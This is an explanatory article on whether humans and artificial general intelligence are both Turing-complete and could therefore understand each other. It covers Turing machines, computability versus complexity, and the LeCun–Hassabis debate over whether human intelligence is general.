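# Humans and AGI as General Intelligences: Turing Completeness and Mutual Understanding

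## The argument and the computing ideas behind it

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ in detail, but the term generally means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Many who write about AGI expect that a system which reached that level would go on to surpass it, which raises the question of whether a future AI could be to humans as humans are to dogs. A dog can read people's moods and learn household routines, but it cannot understand what a mortgage is, however patiently someone explains it. If people were equally unable to understand an AGI's thoughts, nobody could check its reasons, argue with it or learn what it had discovered.

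Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a similar comparison in 1987, when he told Omni magazine that he could imagine a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to humans. He added that he was "rooting for the machines", as reprinted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the example of gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the example illustrates helplessness without establishing which capacities would put people in that position. Bostrom's example also doesn't settle the question about dogs and mortgages, which is about comprehension rather than power, because an AI could have great power over people who understood it perfectly well.

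On comprehension, some computer scientists and philosophers answer that the gap could never be of the dog-and-human kind. In their view humans have already crossed a threshold of computing ability above which there is no further threshold to cross, and an AGI would stand on the same side of it. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Humans are Turing-complete: given enough time and memory, a person can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out.
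2. An AGI would be Turing-complete too, and no more than that.
3. Any two such machines can simulate each other.
4. Being able to simulate a mind means being able to understand it.
5. The cost of doing so, in time, memory and effort, is bearable.

So communication and mutual understanding between humans and AGIs are tractable.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that computing power has a ceiling, so people could follow even a much faster mind in slow motion. David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, told Patel in *David Deutsch* that brains are Turing-complete hardware limited only by speed and memory, both of which technology can extend. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes the brain as a biological approximation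 to a Turing machine that could in theory learn anything computable. The five-step form is a reconstruction, and the three men rely on it to different degrees. Aaronson's version rests mostly on premises 3 and 5. Deutsch considers hardware only half the matter and adds a separate argument about explanations. Hassabis accepts something close to premise 1 but does not draw the conclusion.

Only premise 3 is a theorem. Premise 1 depends partly on what people mean when they call themselves "general", which is the subject of "Whether human intelligence is general". Premises 1 and 2 both depend on the technical results in "Whether brains and language models are Turing-complete". "What Turing completeness alone does not provide" and "Whether humans and AGIs could grasp the same explanations" test premise 4, the step from simulating a mind to understanding it. "Whether slowing an AI down would make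 it understandable" covers the resource demands in premise 5. Even if all five premises held, two minds would still have to communicate in practice, so three sections test the conclusion directly: "Communication without a shared language", "Whether different minds would share concepts" and "How well people understand what AI systems find and say". "What shared generality does and does not imply" brings the results together.

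### A Turing machine at work

The vocabulary of the first three premises goes back to 1936, when the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device to define what it means to compute something. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol or a blank. A head reads and writes one cell at a time and can move left or right. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and it follows a finite list of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and the symbol being read, which symbol to write, which way to move one cell, and which state to enter next.

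A Turing machine can add 1 to any binary number with two working states. In the first state, "seek", the machine leaves every 0 and 1 as it is and moves right. When it meets a blank, it steps back left and changes to the second state, "carry". In "carry", if the head reads a 1, the machine changes it to a 0 and moves left to carry the 1 to the next digit. If the head reads a 0 or a blank, the machine changes it to a 1 and halts. The trace below shows the machine starting on the leftmost digit of 1011, with the head's position in round brackets and a dot for the blank cell.

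| Step | State | Tape | What the machine does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | seek | (1) 0 1 1 · | moves right |
| 1 | seek | 1 (0) 1 1 · | moves right |
| 2 | seek | 1 0 (1) 1 · | moves right |
| 3 | seek | 1 0 1 (1) · | moves right |
| 4 | seek | 1 0 1 1 (·) | moves left, changes to carry |
| 5 | carry | 1 0 1 (1) · | writes 0, moves left |
| 6 | carry | 1 0 (1) 0 · | writes 0, moves left |
| 7 | carry | 1 (0) 0 0 · | writes 1, halts |
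| 8 | halted | 1 (1) 0 0 · | nothing |

In binary, 1011 is eleven and 1100 is twelve. The head reads the same 1 at steps 3 and 5, but the machine responds differently because its state has changed. The state is the machine's only memory apart from the tape. The same few rules can add 1 to a number a million digits long, and adding 1 to an n-digit number takes at most 2n + 2 steps.

In *Position*, a paper on the computing power of language models, Cui, Wei and He (2026) give the standard definitions. A function is Turing-computable if some Turing machine, started on any input x, halts with output y exactly when the function takes x to y. If the function has no value for x, the machine runs for ever. A collection of devices is Turing-complete if, for every Turing-computable function, some device in the collection computes it. They point out that each device must therefore accept inputs of unlimited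 length. This definition applies to a collection, but premise 1 is about a single person, who cannot be swapped for another whenever the task changes, so the argument needs another of Turing's ideas.

### The universal machine and simulation

The adding machine can only add, but Turing showed that one fixed machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other if its tape carries a description of that machine. The adder has six rules, one for each pairing of a working state with a symbol, and these can be written as a string of symbols. The tape holds that string, followed by the input 1011 and a note of the adder's current state and the cell it is reading. The universal machine repeatedly looks up the current state and symbol, searches the list for the matching rule, makes the change the rule specifies, and updates the note. Given an input x and ⟨M⟩, the description of a machine M,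 the universal machine U produces whatever M would have produced from x, and runs forever if M would have.

Every programmable computer works on this principle. When people call a single computer or person Turing-complete, they mean that it can do what U does.

A reader who checked the table row by row was playing that part by hand, which is most of the intuitive case for premise 1. Someone who can follow six rules with a pencil can follow six thousand, given enough paper and patience. Premise 4 needs a separate argument, because a reader can work through all eight steps correctly without noticing that the machine is adding.

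Simulation means that one machine reproduces another's computation step by step. If two machines are both universal, each can take the other's description and run it, so premise 3 follows. Simulation can still require extra memory and time. Cui and colleagues note that a one-tape machine can simulate a machine with several tapes, and the memory it uses grows by at most the number of tapes. The time can grow more, because the single head has to move back and forth between the sections of tape that represent the separate tapes. Simulating t steps of the original can take roughly t² steps. The time also depends on the size of the simulated machine. In the plain design just described, the universal machine searches the rule list again at every step, so a machine with a billion rules takes far longer to simulate than one with six.

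### Finite automata

A finite automaton, such as a turnstile or a simple vending machine, falls short of the threshold. It has a fixed number of internal states and no tape to write on. It reads its input once, from left to right, and outputs yes or no. It can check whether a binary number is even or whether a word contains a double letter, but not whether brackets match when they may nest to any depth. For example, the brackets match in `((()))` but not in `((())`.

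Suppose an automaton with 100 states could check whether brackets match. On separate runs, it reads every number of opening brackets from 0 to 100. That makes 101 different openings and only 100 states, so two of the openings, say 7 brackets and 12 brackets, must leave the automaton in the same state. If 7 closing brackets then follow each, the first string matches and the second does not, but the automaton must give the same answer for both because it was in the same state when the closing brackets began. The same argument applies to any fixed number of states. A Turing machine can do the task because it can go back and forth along its tape, crossing off matched pairs until none are left.

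Strictly speaking, every real computer is a finite automaton. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds 128 billion bits, so its memory has a finite number of possible states, 2 to the power of 128 billion. The same is true of a brain, which also has finitely many states. Calling a physical device Turing-complete is therefore an idealisation. It means that the device would keep working in the same way if someone kept supplying more memory. This idealisation looks natural for a person with a notebook, and Turing arrived at his machine by thinking about a human clerk calculating on squared paper.

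Nobody has shown that the dog falls on the automaton's side of the line and the human on the other. Deutsch himself told Patel that an ape's brain could in principle run a fully human intellect, if someone could make the intricate changes to its neurons needed to install one. If he is right, an ape mainly lacks the program, and the power of the hardware does not set humans apart from other animals.

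### The Church-Turing thesis

According to premise 2, an AGI is Turing-complete "and no more". The justification for "and no more" is the Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. According to this thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person with unlimited time and paper could calculate by following a definite procedure. No one can prove this as a theorem, because "definite procedure" is an informal notion. The evidence for it is that Church, Turing and others formalized the notion in very different ways and all arrived at the same class of functions.

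Turing machines cannot solve every problem. No Turing machine can take the description of any machine together with its input and always determine correctly whether that machine will eventually halt. Suppose one could, and call it H. Build a second machine, D, which takes a machine's description and uses H to check whether that machine halts when given its own description. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own description, it halts exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The same limit applies to a laptop and to an AGI that runs on a digital computer.

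The original Church-Turing thesis is about procedures that people follow. A stronger, physical version, which Deutsch helped to formulate in the 1980s, holds that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Quantum computers are consistent with this version in the sense that matters here, because an ordinary Turing machine can simulate them, although the known methods are impractically slow for some tasks.

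The argument runs in two directions, and each needs different assumptions. For a human to simulate an AGI, the human must be at least Turing-complete, and the AGI must do nothing beyond a Turing machine. Any AGI that runs on ordinary chips meets the second condition. Hassabis expects AGI to run on such chips, and in *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* he described these computers to Fridman as "Turing machines in effect". For an AGI to simulate a human, the human brain must do nothing beyond a Turing machine, which requires the physical version of the thesis. The physicist Roger Penrose, the best-known dissenter, holds that mathematical insight involves something no Turing machine can do. If he were right, an AGI running on an ordinary computer could not fully simulate human mathematical insight.

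### Description length

A computable object may still need a long program to produce it. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal machine print it. A million digits of 010101… have a tiny description length, because a program can simply print "01" half a million times. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a description length of about a million bits. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

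The measure depends partly on which universal machine runs the program. If U and V are both universal, a fixed translating program lets U run anything written for V, so an object's description length on U can exceed its description length on V by at most the length of that translator. This gives premise 3 a quantitative form and is encouraging for the argument, because it limits how much an object's simplicity can depend on the machine. But the theorem doesn't limit the translator's length, and a translator between two very different minds might be enormous.

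Human reading speed puts a rough limit on how much one person can read in a lifetime. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would read about 2.6 billion words. An idea whose shortest statement was longer than that would still be computable, but no one could finish reading it.

### What a machine can compute, and what it can compute in time

Everything up to premise 3 concerns what machines can compute in principle, with no limit on time or memory. Premise 5 and the word "tractable" in the conclusion concern what they can compute with the resources they have. Computer scientists treat these as separate subjects, called computability and complexity. Most of the dispute over the argument is about whether a given step makes an unacknowledged shift from one to the other.

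Deutsch himself makes this distinction when he says that brains can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory. His example is the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4 × 10³⁰ different round trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need some ten thousand times the present age of the universe. The problem is still trivially computable, because a program can try every route and keep the shortest. The choice of algorithm affects how long a problem takes but not whether it is computable. Better algorithms can solve the thirty-city case in moments, though Deutsch's point still holds for larger cases.

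Hassabis has built his career on problems that are computable in principle but too large to solve by trying every possibility. He tells Manyika in their conversation that an average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and that the game of Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. Trying every protein shape in turn would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had already worked out, and could then find plausible shapes for new proteins within seconds. Structure prediction was already computable before AlphaFold, but a great deal of computing done in advance narrowed the search and made it fast. Nobody knows how far this approach extends. Whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Hassabis suspects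 that the answer is no.

This counts both for and against premise 5. Step-by-step simulation is sure to work, but like solving the travelling salesman problem by trying every route, it may be impractically slow. A human who had to understand an AGI by tracing each of its operations would have great difficulty. However, people rarely understand anything that way. They follow a proof or a plan through a summary that leaves out nearly all the steps. How much time and effort it takes to understand an AGI therefore depends on whether such summaries of its thoughts exist and are short enough for a person to use.

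## Whether human intelligence is general

Premise 1 concerns what a person could compute with unlimited time and paper. People who call human intelligence "general" often mean something looser, and they tend to conflate three ideas.

A system has human-level intelligence if it does as well as people at the things people do. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve a very wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones, and a system can have more or less of it. Universal intelligence is an idealised ability to learn or solve anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was above human level at that one task but had almost no generality. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep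 Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

Definitions of AGI draw on all three ideas. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by which tasks count and whether a system must already be able to do those tasks or only be able to learn them. Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can do. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which leaves out unpaid tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it has had. A system that needed a thousand years of practice for each new job could meet OpenAI's definition and still do badly on Chollet's measure. David Deutsch defines AGI in terms of explanations,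 as discussed in "Whether humans and AGIs could grasp the same explanations".

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's departing AI chief, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He called people's sense of their own generality "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, in which machines easily beat people because good play requires searching a large tree of possible moves and replies, and human brains lack the speed and memory to do that.

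Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that in theory, "in the Turing Machine sense", a general system's architecture can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and AI foundation models (the large models behind today's chatbots) as "approximate Turing Machines". He found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He added that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, may not play optimally, but has a finite memory and limited time for each move.

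Hassabis uses his terms loosely here. He describes generality as the ability to learn anything computable, given unlimited resources, which most people in this debate would call universality. The "universal intelligence" that he accuses LeCun of demanding seems to be something stronger, a finite system that in practice is good at everything. He also does not think that approximating a Turing machine is enough for AGI. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that he had said current AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

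The chess example concerns speed, so it does not refute him. A person with a chess engine's program and enough paper could work out the engine's moves by hand. If the engine examines a million positions a second, reproducing one second of its work at a minute per position would take nearly two years. This is a serious difficulty for premise 5, on the resources simulation requires, but it does not affect premise 1.

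Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun, replying to Hassabis, called the disagreement largely semantic and conceded that the brain is Turing-complete in theory. But he maintained that the brain is very inefficient at most computational problems under real constraints and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

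The arithmetic behind the point about functions can be reconstructed from an example that LeCun had been using since 2019. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, one eye can send 2 to the power of a million different signals, or about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰. A yes/no visual task, such as detecting a tiger, assigns a yes or a no to every possible signal, so there are 2 to the power of 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ such tasks. Suppose that a brain has 100 trillion connections and that 32 bits can describe each one. Describing the whole brain then takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which allows at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different brains. Even if each brain performed a different task, together they would cover almost none of the possible tasks.

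The count is right, but it applies to every physical device. Even a computer made from all the atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰ of them, could not store a typical function of this kind, so the count does not distinguish people from an AGI. It also doesn't refute Hassabis's theoretical claim, because he assumed enough memory, and a machine with room for the whole table of answers can compute any function with finitely many inputs. Almost none of these functions has a pattern to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that nearly all long strings of bits are incompressible, and the functions' tables of yeses and noes are strings of this kind. The count would weaken Hassabis's position only if "extremely general" meant covering a large share of all functions, including the patternless ones, and he gave no sign of meaning that.

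LeCun's 2019 version of the example, quoted in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021), is harder to dismiss. LeCun imagines cutting someone's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the nerve's million fibres into a random but fixed order. The visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the scene, and LeCun is confident that the person would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. The scrambled scene still has a lot of structure. A list of where each fibre went takes about 20 million bits, a few megabytes, and a computer with that list could restore the picture at once. Human hardware would therefore fail at a task with a modest description.

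A person who could never learn to see through the device could still work out what was in front of it if someone printed the scrambled picture as a million dots and supplied the list. The person could use the list to put the dots back by hand, which would take about twelve days at one dot a second without rest.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides in this debate cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. Some of the theorems concern search and others concern learning from examples. The learning version can be shown in a small table.

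Suppose a learner wants to know which of three mushrooms, A, B and C, are edible. Each is either edible or not, so there are eight possible labellings. The learner tests A and finds it edible, which leaves four possible labellings of B and C. The learner then guesses one of them. The rows below are the four possible guesses, the middle columns are the four possible truths, and each number is how many of the two labels are right.

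| Guess for B, C | Truth: yes, yes | Truth: yes, no | Truth: no, yes | Truth: no, no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every row averages one right answer out of two, whether the learner assumes that B and C resemble A, assumes that they differ from it, or tosses a coin. The result is the same if A turns out to be poisonous. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a general formula for the average error on unseen points, which is (n − 1)/n for n possible labels, whatever the learning algorithm. That is one half for two labels and nine tenths for the ten digits.

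The result depends on giving all the labellings equal weight. If the three mushrooms grew in the same patch, they are probably the same species. Suppose that, once A has proved edible, there is a 70 per cent chance that B and C are both edible and a 10 per cent chance of each of the other three possibilities. A learner who guesses "yes, yes" now gets 1.6 out of 2 right on average, and one who guesses "no, no" gets 0.4. The first learner does better only because it assumes that similar things have similar labels, which happens to be true in this patch.

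The theorem shows that every learner needs assumptions that suit the problems it meets. It does not show that broad learning is impossible in a world with regularities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the theorems assume no structure to exploit, whereas the actual world is "massively structured" and a preference for simple hypotheses does well in it. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet likewise observes that the tasks that arise under our laws of physics are nothing like an even sample of all conceivable tasks.

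Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no system can meet a definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They then restate this in terms of energy, saying that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. The energy argument is a different one, and it works only if the tasks have little in common. Otherwise effort spent on one task also helps with others, as learning arithmetic helps with bookkeeping, navigation and cricket scoring. Yampolskiy makes the opposite mistake when he suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by holding many algorithms and choosing among them. A rule for choosing an algorithm is itself an algorithm, and it too would be right half the time if all labellings were equally likely. The theorem applies to both people and machines, so it gives no reason to expect an AGI to be general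 where people are not.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Hutter had already dealt with the problem of weighting in 2007. They wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to people, animals and machines alike. They began from an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

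Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent under test, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's description length. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is its average success over all environments in E, with simpler ones counting for more. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

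The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. The usual forms of the no-free-lunch theorem do not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because it does not weight all environments equally.

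Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, since it can pick up some regularity almost anywhere. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected outcome. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and no one can calculate Υ exactly, because description length is uncomputable. The ranking of agents also depends on the choice of universal machine, because description length does. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial".

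Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments but did not know how they would do in complicated ones. They noted that much of the human brain is set up to process signals from human sense organs and is thus "quite specialised". They wondered whether some machine-learning programs might score as well as people, but nobody has the measurements to answer that.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, as a definition of AGI because no finite system could do well in so many environments. But Υ gives every agent a score, and using it does not require any agent to reach the maximum. Goldfeder and colleagues also report that Legg and Hutter preferred the term "universal intelligence" because human intelligence is "far too limited". But in the 2007 paper, those words describe the view that a machine is intelligent when it shows the properties people associate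 with human intelligence.

### The case against human generality

The paper LeCun wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and a third co-author is the fullest statement of his side. It separates two claims behind calling humans general. The first is that an educated adult has a wide range of abilities, such as planning, movement, abstract thought and spatial reasoning. The second is that people can specialise in anything, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both claims circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then finds that humans have it. In reply to the first, they suggest asking an ordinary adult to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. In reply to the second, they point to Carlsen, the best player that human adaptation to chess has produced, and note that it is not especially hard to write a program that beats him. They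 conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who infers from a list of human skills that humans can learn everything. It has less force against Hassabis, who uses the Turing machine as his standard of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to him that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. This reply repeats the counting argument and has the same weakness, since no physical system could handle most of the problems that people can't.

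They would replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks, not by how many it can already perform. They expect specialised systems to reach this goal first, and cite AlphaFold, which was designed only to predict protein structures. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They don't say what makes a task useful, though their definition relies on that word to exclude the infinitely many pointless tasks that make other definitions unworkable. Most people would also call such a system general, since it could learn any human task better than people, and other tasks too.

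The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similar view of humans from a very different definition. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), where his argument first appeared, he objects to treating AGI and human-level AI as the same thing. He imagines a company unveiling a human-level AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913 and defending it by saying that most people cannot do this in their heads either. Yampolskiy considers an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He concludes that humans are not general, because AI systems can learn things that unaided humans cannot. By 2020, for example, AI systems could estimate what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and predict from a photograph of the retina whether a person smokes.

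These are better examples than random functions, because the patterns are real and machines have found them. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, adds some that need no machine. People are fairly good at finding the shortest route in the travelling-salesman problem, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule. They also cannot visualise four dimensions. But mathematicians routinely use algebra to work in four dimensions, and anyone who knows the simple rule can follow it with a pencil. Yampolskiy excludes such aids by considering humans without computers, and he treats a task as impossible for humans if they could not learn it efficiently. He proposes testing this by checking whether 120 years would be long enough at human processing speeds. So when he writes that humans "can't emulate some computer algorithms", he is denying premise 3 only for a person with limited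 time.

Yampolskiy equates AGI with superintelligence because, by his definition, an AGI can learn whatever any agent can learn, and no superintelligence could go beyond that. By this standard, a machine that matched the best human experts in every field would still fall short of AGI.

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, is less concerned with whether people count as general than with why they think as they do. A psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, he traces the distinctive features of human thought to three shortages:

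- **Time.** Everything a person learns has to come from less than a million hours of experience, so people need strong built-in expectations that let them learn from few examples. GPT-3, the leading language model when Griffiths wrote, had trained on text that would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud.
- **Computation.** Each person has one brain of fixed power, so people break problems into parts and set themselves subgoals.
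- **Communication.** People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they have language, teaching, writing and institutions that build up knowledge over generations.

An AI system need not share these shortages. Its owners can buy more data and processors, and can copy what one machine has learned directly to another. Griffiths illustrates the difference with the Rubik's cube. Mathematicians have shown that 20 moves are enough to solve the cube from any position, but the shortest solutions have little structure and are stored in a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves. Their methods rely on a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences and on intermediate goals such as finishing one side, and they fit in a short booklet. Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien for a similar reason. The program may choose a move because it slightly improves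 the odds many moves later, without any subgoal that a player could name.

This matters more for mutual understanding than whether people deserve the word "general". Both ways of solving the cube are computable, and a person can carry out either, but only the human method has intermediate goals that someone could explain to a beginner. Griffiths does not claim that AI will always lack such goals. A machine such as a space probe, which has to work alone in real time with poor communications, would face much the same constraints as a person, and people expect machines that work with them to learn quickly from a few examples. His argument gives reason to expect different styles of thought where the constraints differ, but little indication of how large the differences will be.

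### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment for *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. They start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, quotes Chen's summary that if individual humans possess general intelligence, "current LLMs do too".

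The four take general intelligence to be breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real competence in each. Much of their case consists of rejecting requirements that no person meets. They argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields. It does not require mastery of everything, since nobody has that, and people still count as generally intelligent even though they cannot control eight arms independently as an octopus can. It also does not require superhuman ability or a human-like brain. People judge general intelligence in others through conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and become more confident as the evidence grows.

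They arrange the evidence for machines in three tiers of rising difficulty. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, GPT-4.5 passed as human in 73 per cent of trials, more often than the actual humans did. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. They judge that the models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, and they do not require the third for general intelligence.

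In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring a machine's intelligence from its behaviour. In principle, an enormous lookup table could give a suitable reply to anything typed into it, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He argued that when people infer intelligence from a human's behaviour, they rely on knowing that a human brain produced it, and that considering how a machine produces its answers is not bias. Similarly, a shopper who learns that a shop also stocks convincing artificial fruit should stop trusting a quick glance to tell what is real. Legg and Hutter had considered the lookup table in 2007 and accepted that it would count as intelligent if it performed well across a huge range of environments, regardless of how it did so. The disagreement is therefore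 about whether intelligence depends only on what a system can do or also on how it does it, and further test results would not settle it.

Daniel Story thought Chen and his co-authors were inconsistent, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do but call the objection that humans also do things with their bodies anthropocentric. Will Conner thought they had dismissed agency too quickly. He wrote that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, and that their comparison of language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, does not show otherwise. Martin Peterson, however, found the article convincing.

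Chen and his co-authors grant that language models need far more data than children do, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi answered that the gap between an infant and a language model is so large that it suggests a different kind of learning. Chen and his co-authors also disagree with Goldfeder and colleagues, who judge by speed of learning alone. If AGI means being able to do what people do, a model's long training is irrelevant once it is over, but if AGI means being able to learn what people can learn, the main thing to find out is how much data the model needs for the next unfamiliar task.

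The *Nature* article assumes that humans have general intelligence, suggests that Turing would have assumed this too, and sets aside the view that nobody has it. Kenny Easwaran doubted that Turing would have agreed, and his reasons bear directly on the five-step argument. Turing had a precise notion of universality for computation, but it is not clear that he would have applied it to intelligence, which on a natural reading involves responding well to circumstances and in time. Since simulation is usually slow, Easwaran thought that a universal machine might be much less intelligent than the machine it simulates. He added that the simulated machine's intelligence might be in the code that the universal machine receives, in which case little of it would belong to the machine running that code.

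### Words and facts

LeCun and Hassabis both accept that a brain with unlimited time and memory could compute anything computable, and that actual brains are much better at some things than at others. They disagree about whether to call such a creature general, which no experiment could settle. Most of the disagreement between Yampolskiy, who says that humans lack general intelligence, and Chen's group, who take humans as the standard case of it, is also about what to call general. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the word matters because it names the goal of a whole field, and researchers who think humans are general may aim only to imitate them. That is a reasonable point about research strategy, but it isn't evidence about what human minds can do.

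The five-step argument requires a much weaker claim about human intelligence than people usually make. Premise 1 doesn't require anyone to be good at chess, quick, or free of blind spots. Evidence that people are slow and specialised is relevant instead to premise 5, and to whether an AGI's thoughts would divide into parts that a human mind can handle.

Experiments could help answer some of the factual questions. Researchers could test how steeply human performance falls on structured problems very unlike anything in human evolution, and how much of the loss people recover with notebooks, algebra and computers. They could also measure how much data AI systems need to learn an unfamiliar task. Turing completeness needs a different kind of argument, and even LeCun and his coauthors have not settled on an answer. In December 2025 LeCun conceded that the human brain is Turing-complete in theory,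 but in his paper with Goldfeder, Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, he describes even approximate Turing completeness as "far from an obvious fact".

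## Whether brains and language models are Turing-complete

LeCun's concession and his later doubt need not conflict, because "the brain" can mean a brain alone or a person with something to write on. A brain alone has a finite memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton. A person with a pencil and an unlimited supply of paper can run any program. A similar distinction applies to language models. The neural network alone is not Turing-complete, but some systems that connect it to an outside memory are.

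### Turing's human computer

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations. *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints the pages in which Turing analysed what such a person does, to justify his machine. The person works on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. Turing reduces the page to a single strip, because calculation never needs the second dimension. He then argues that the person has to be finite in several respects. If there were infinitely many symbols, some would look too alike to tell apart. The person can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number without comparing them digit by digit.

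Turing also assumes that only finitely many "states of mind" matter to the calculation, since with infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the clerk would confuse them. He doesn't consider this a serious restriction, because the clerk can write more on the paper instead of using a more complicated state of mind. A machine with a table of rules can then carry out each elementary step, because the step depends only on the clerk's state of mind and the symbols in view, and it only changes one symbol or shifts the clerk's gaze by a limited distance.

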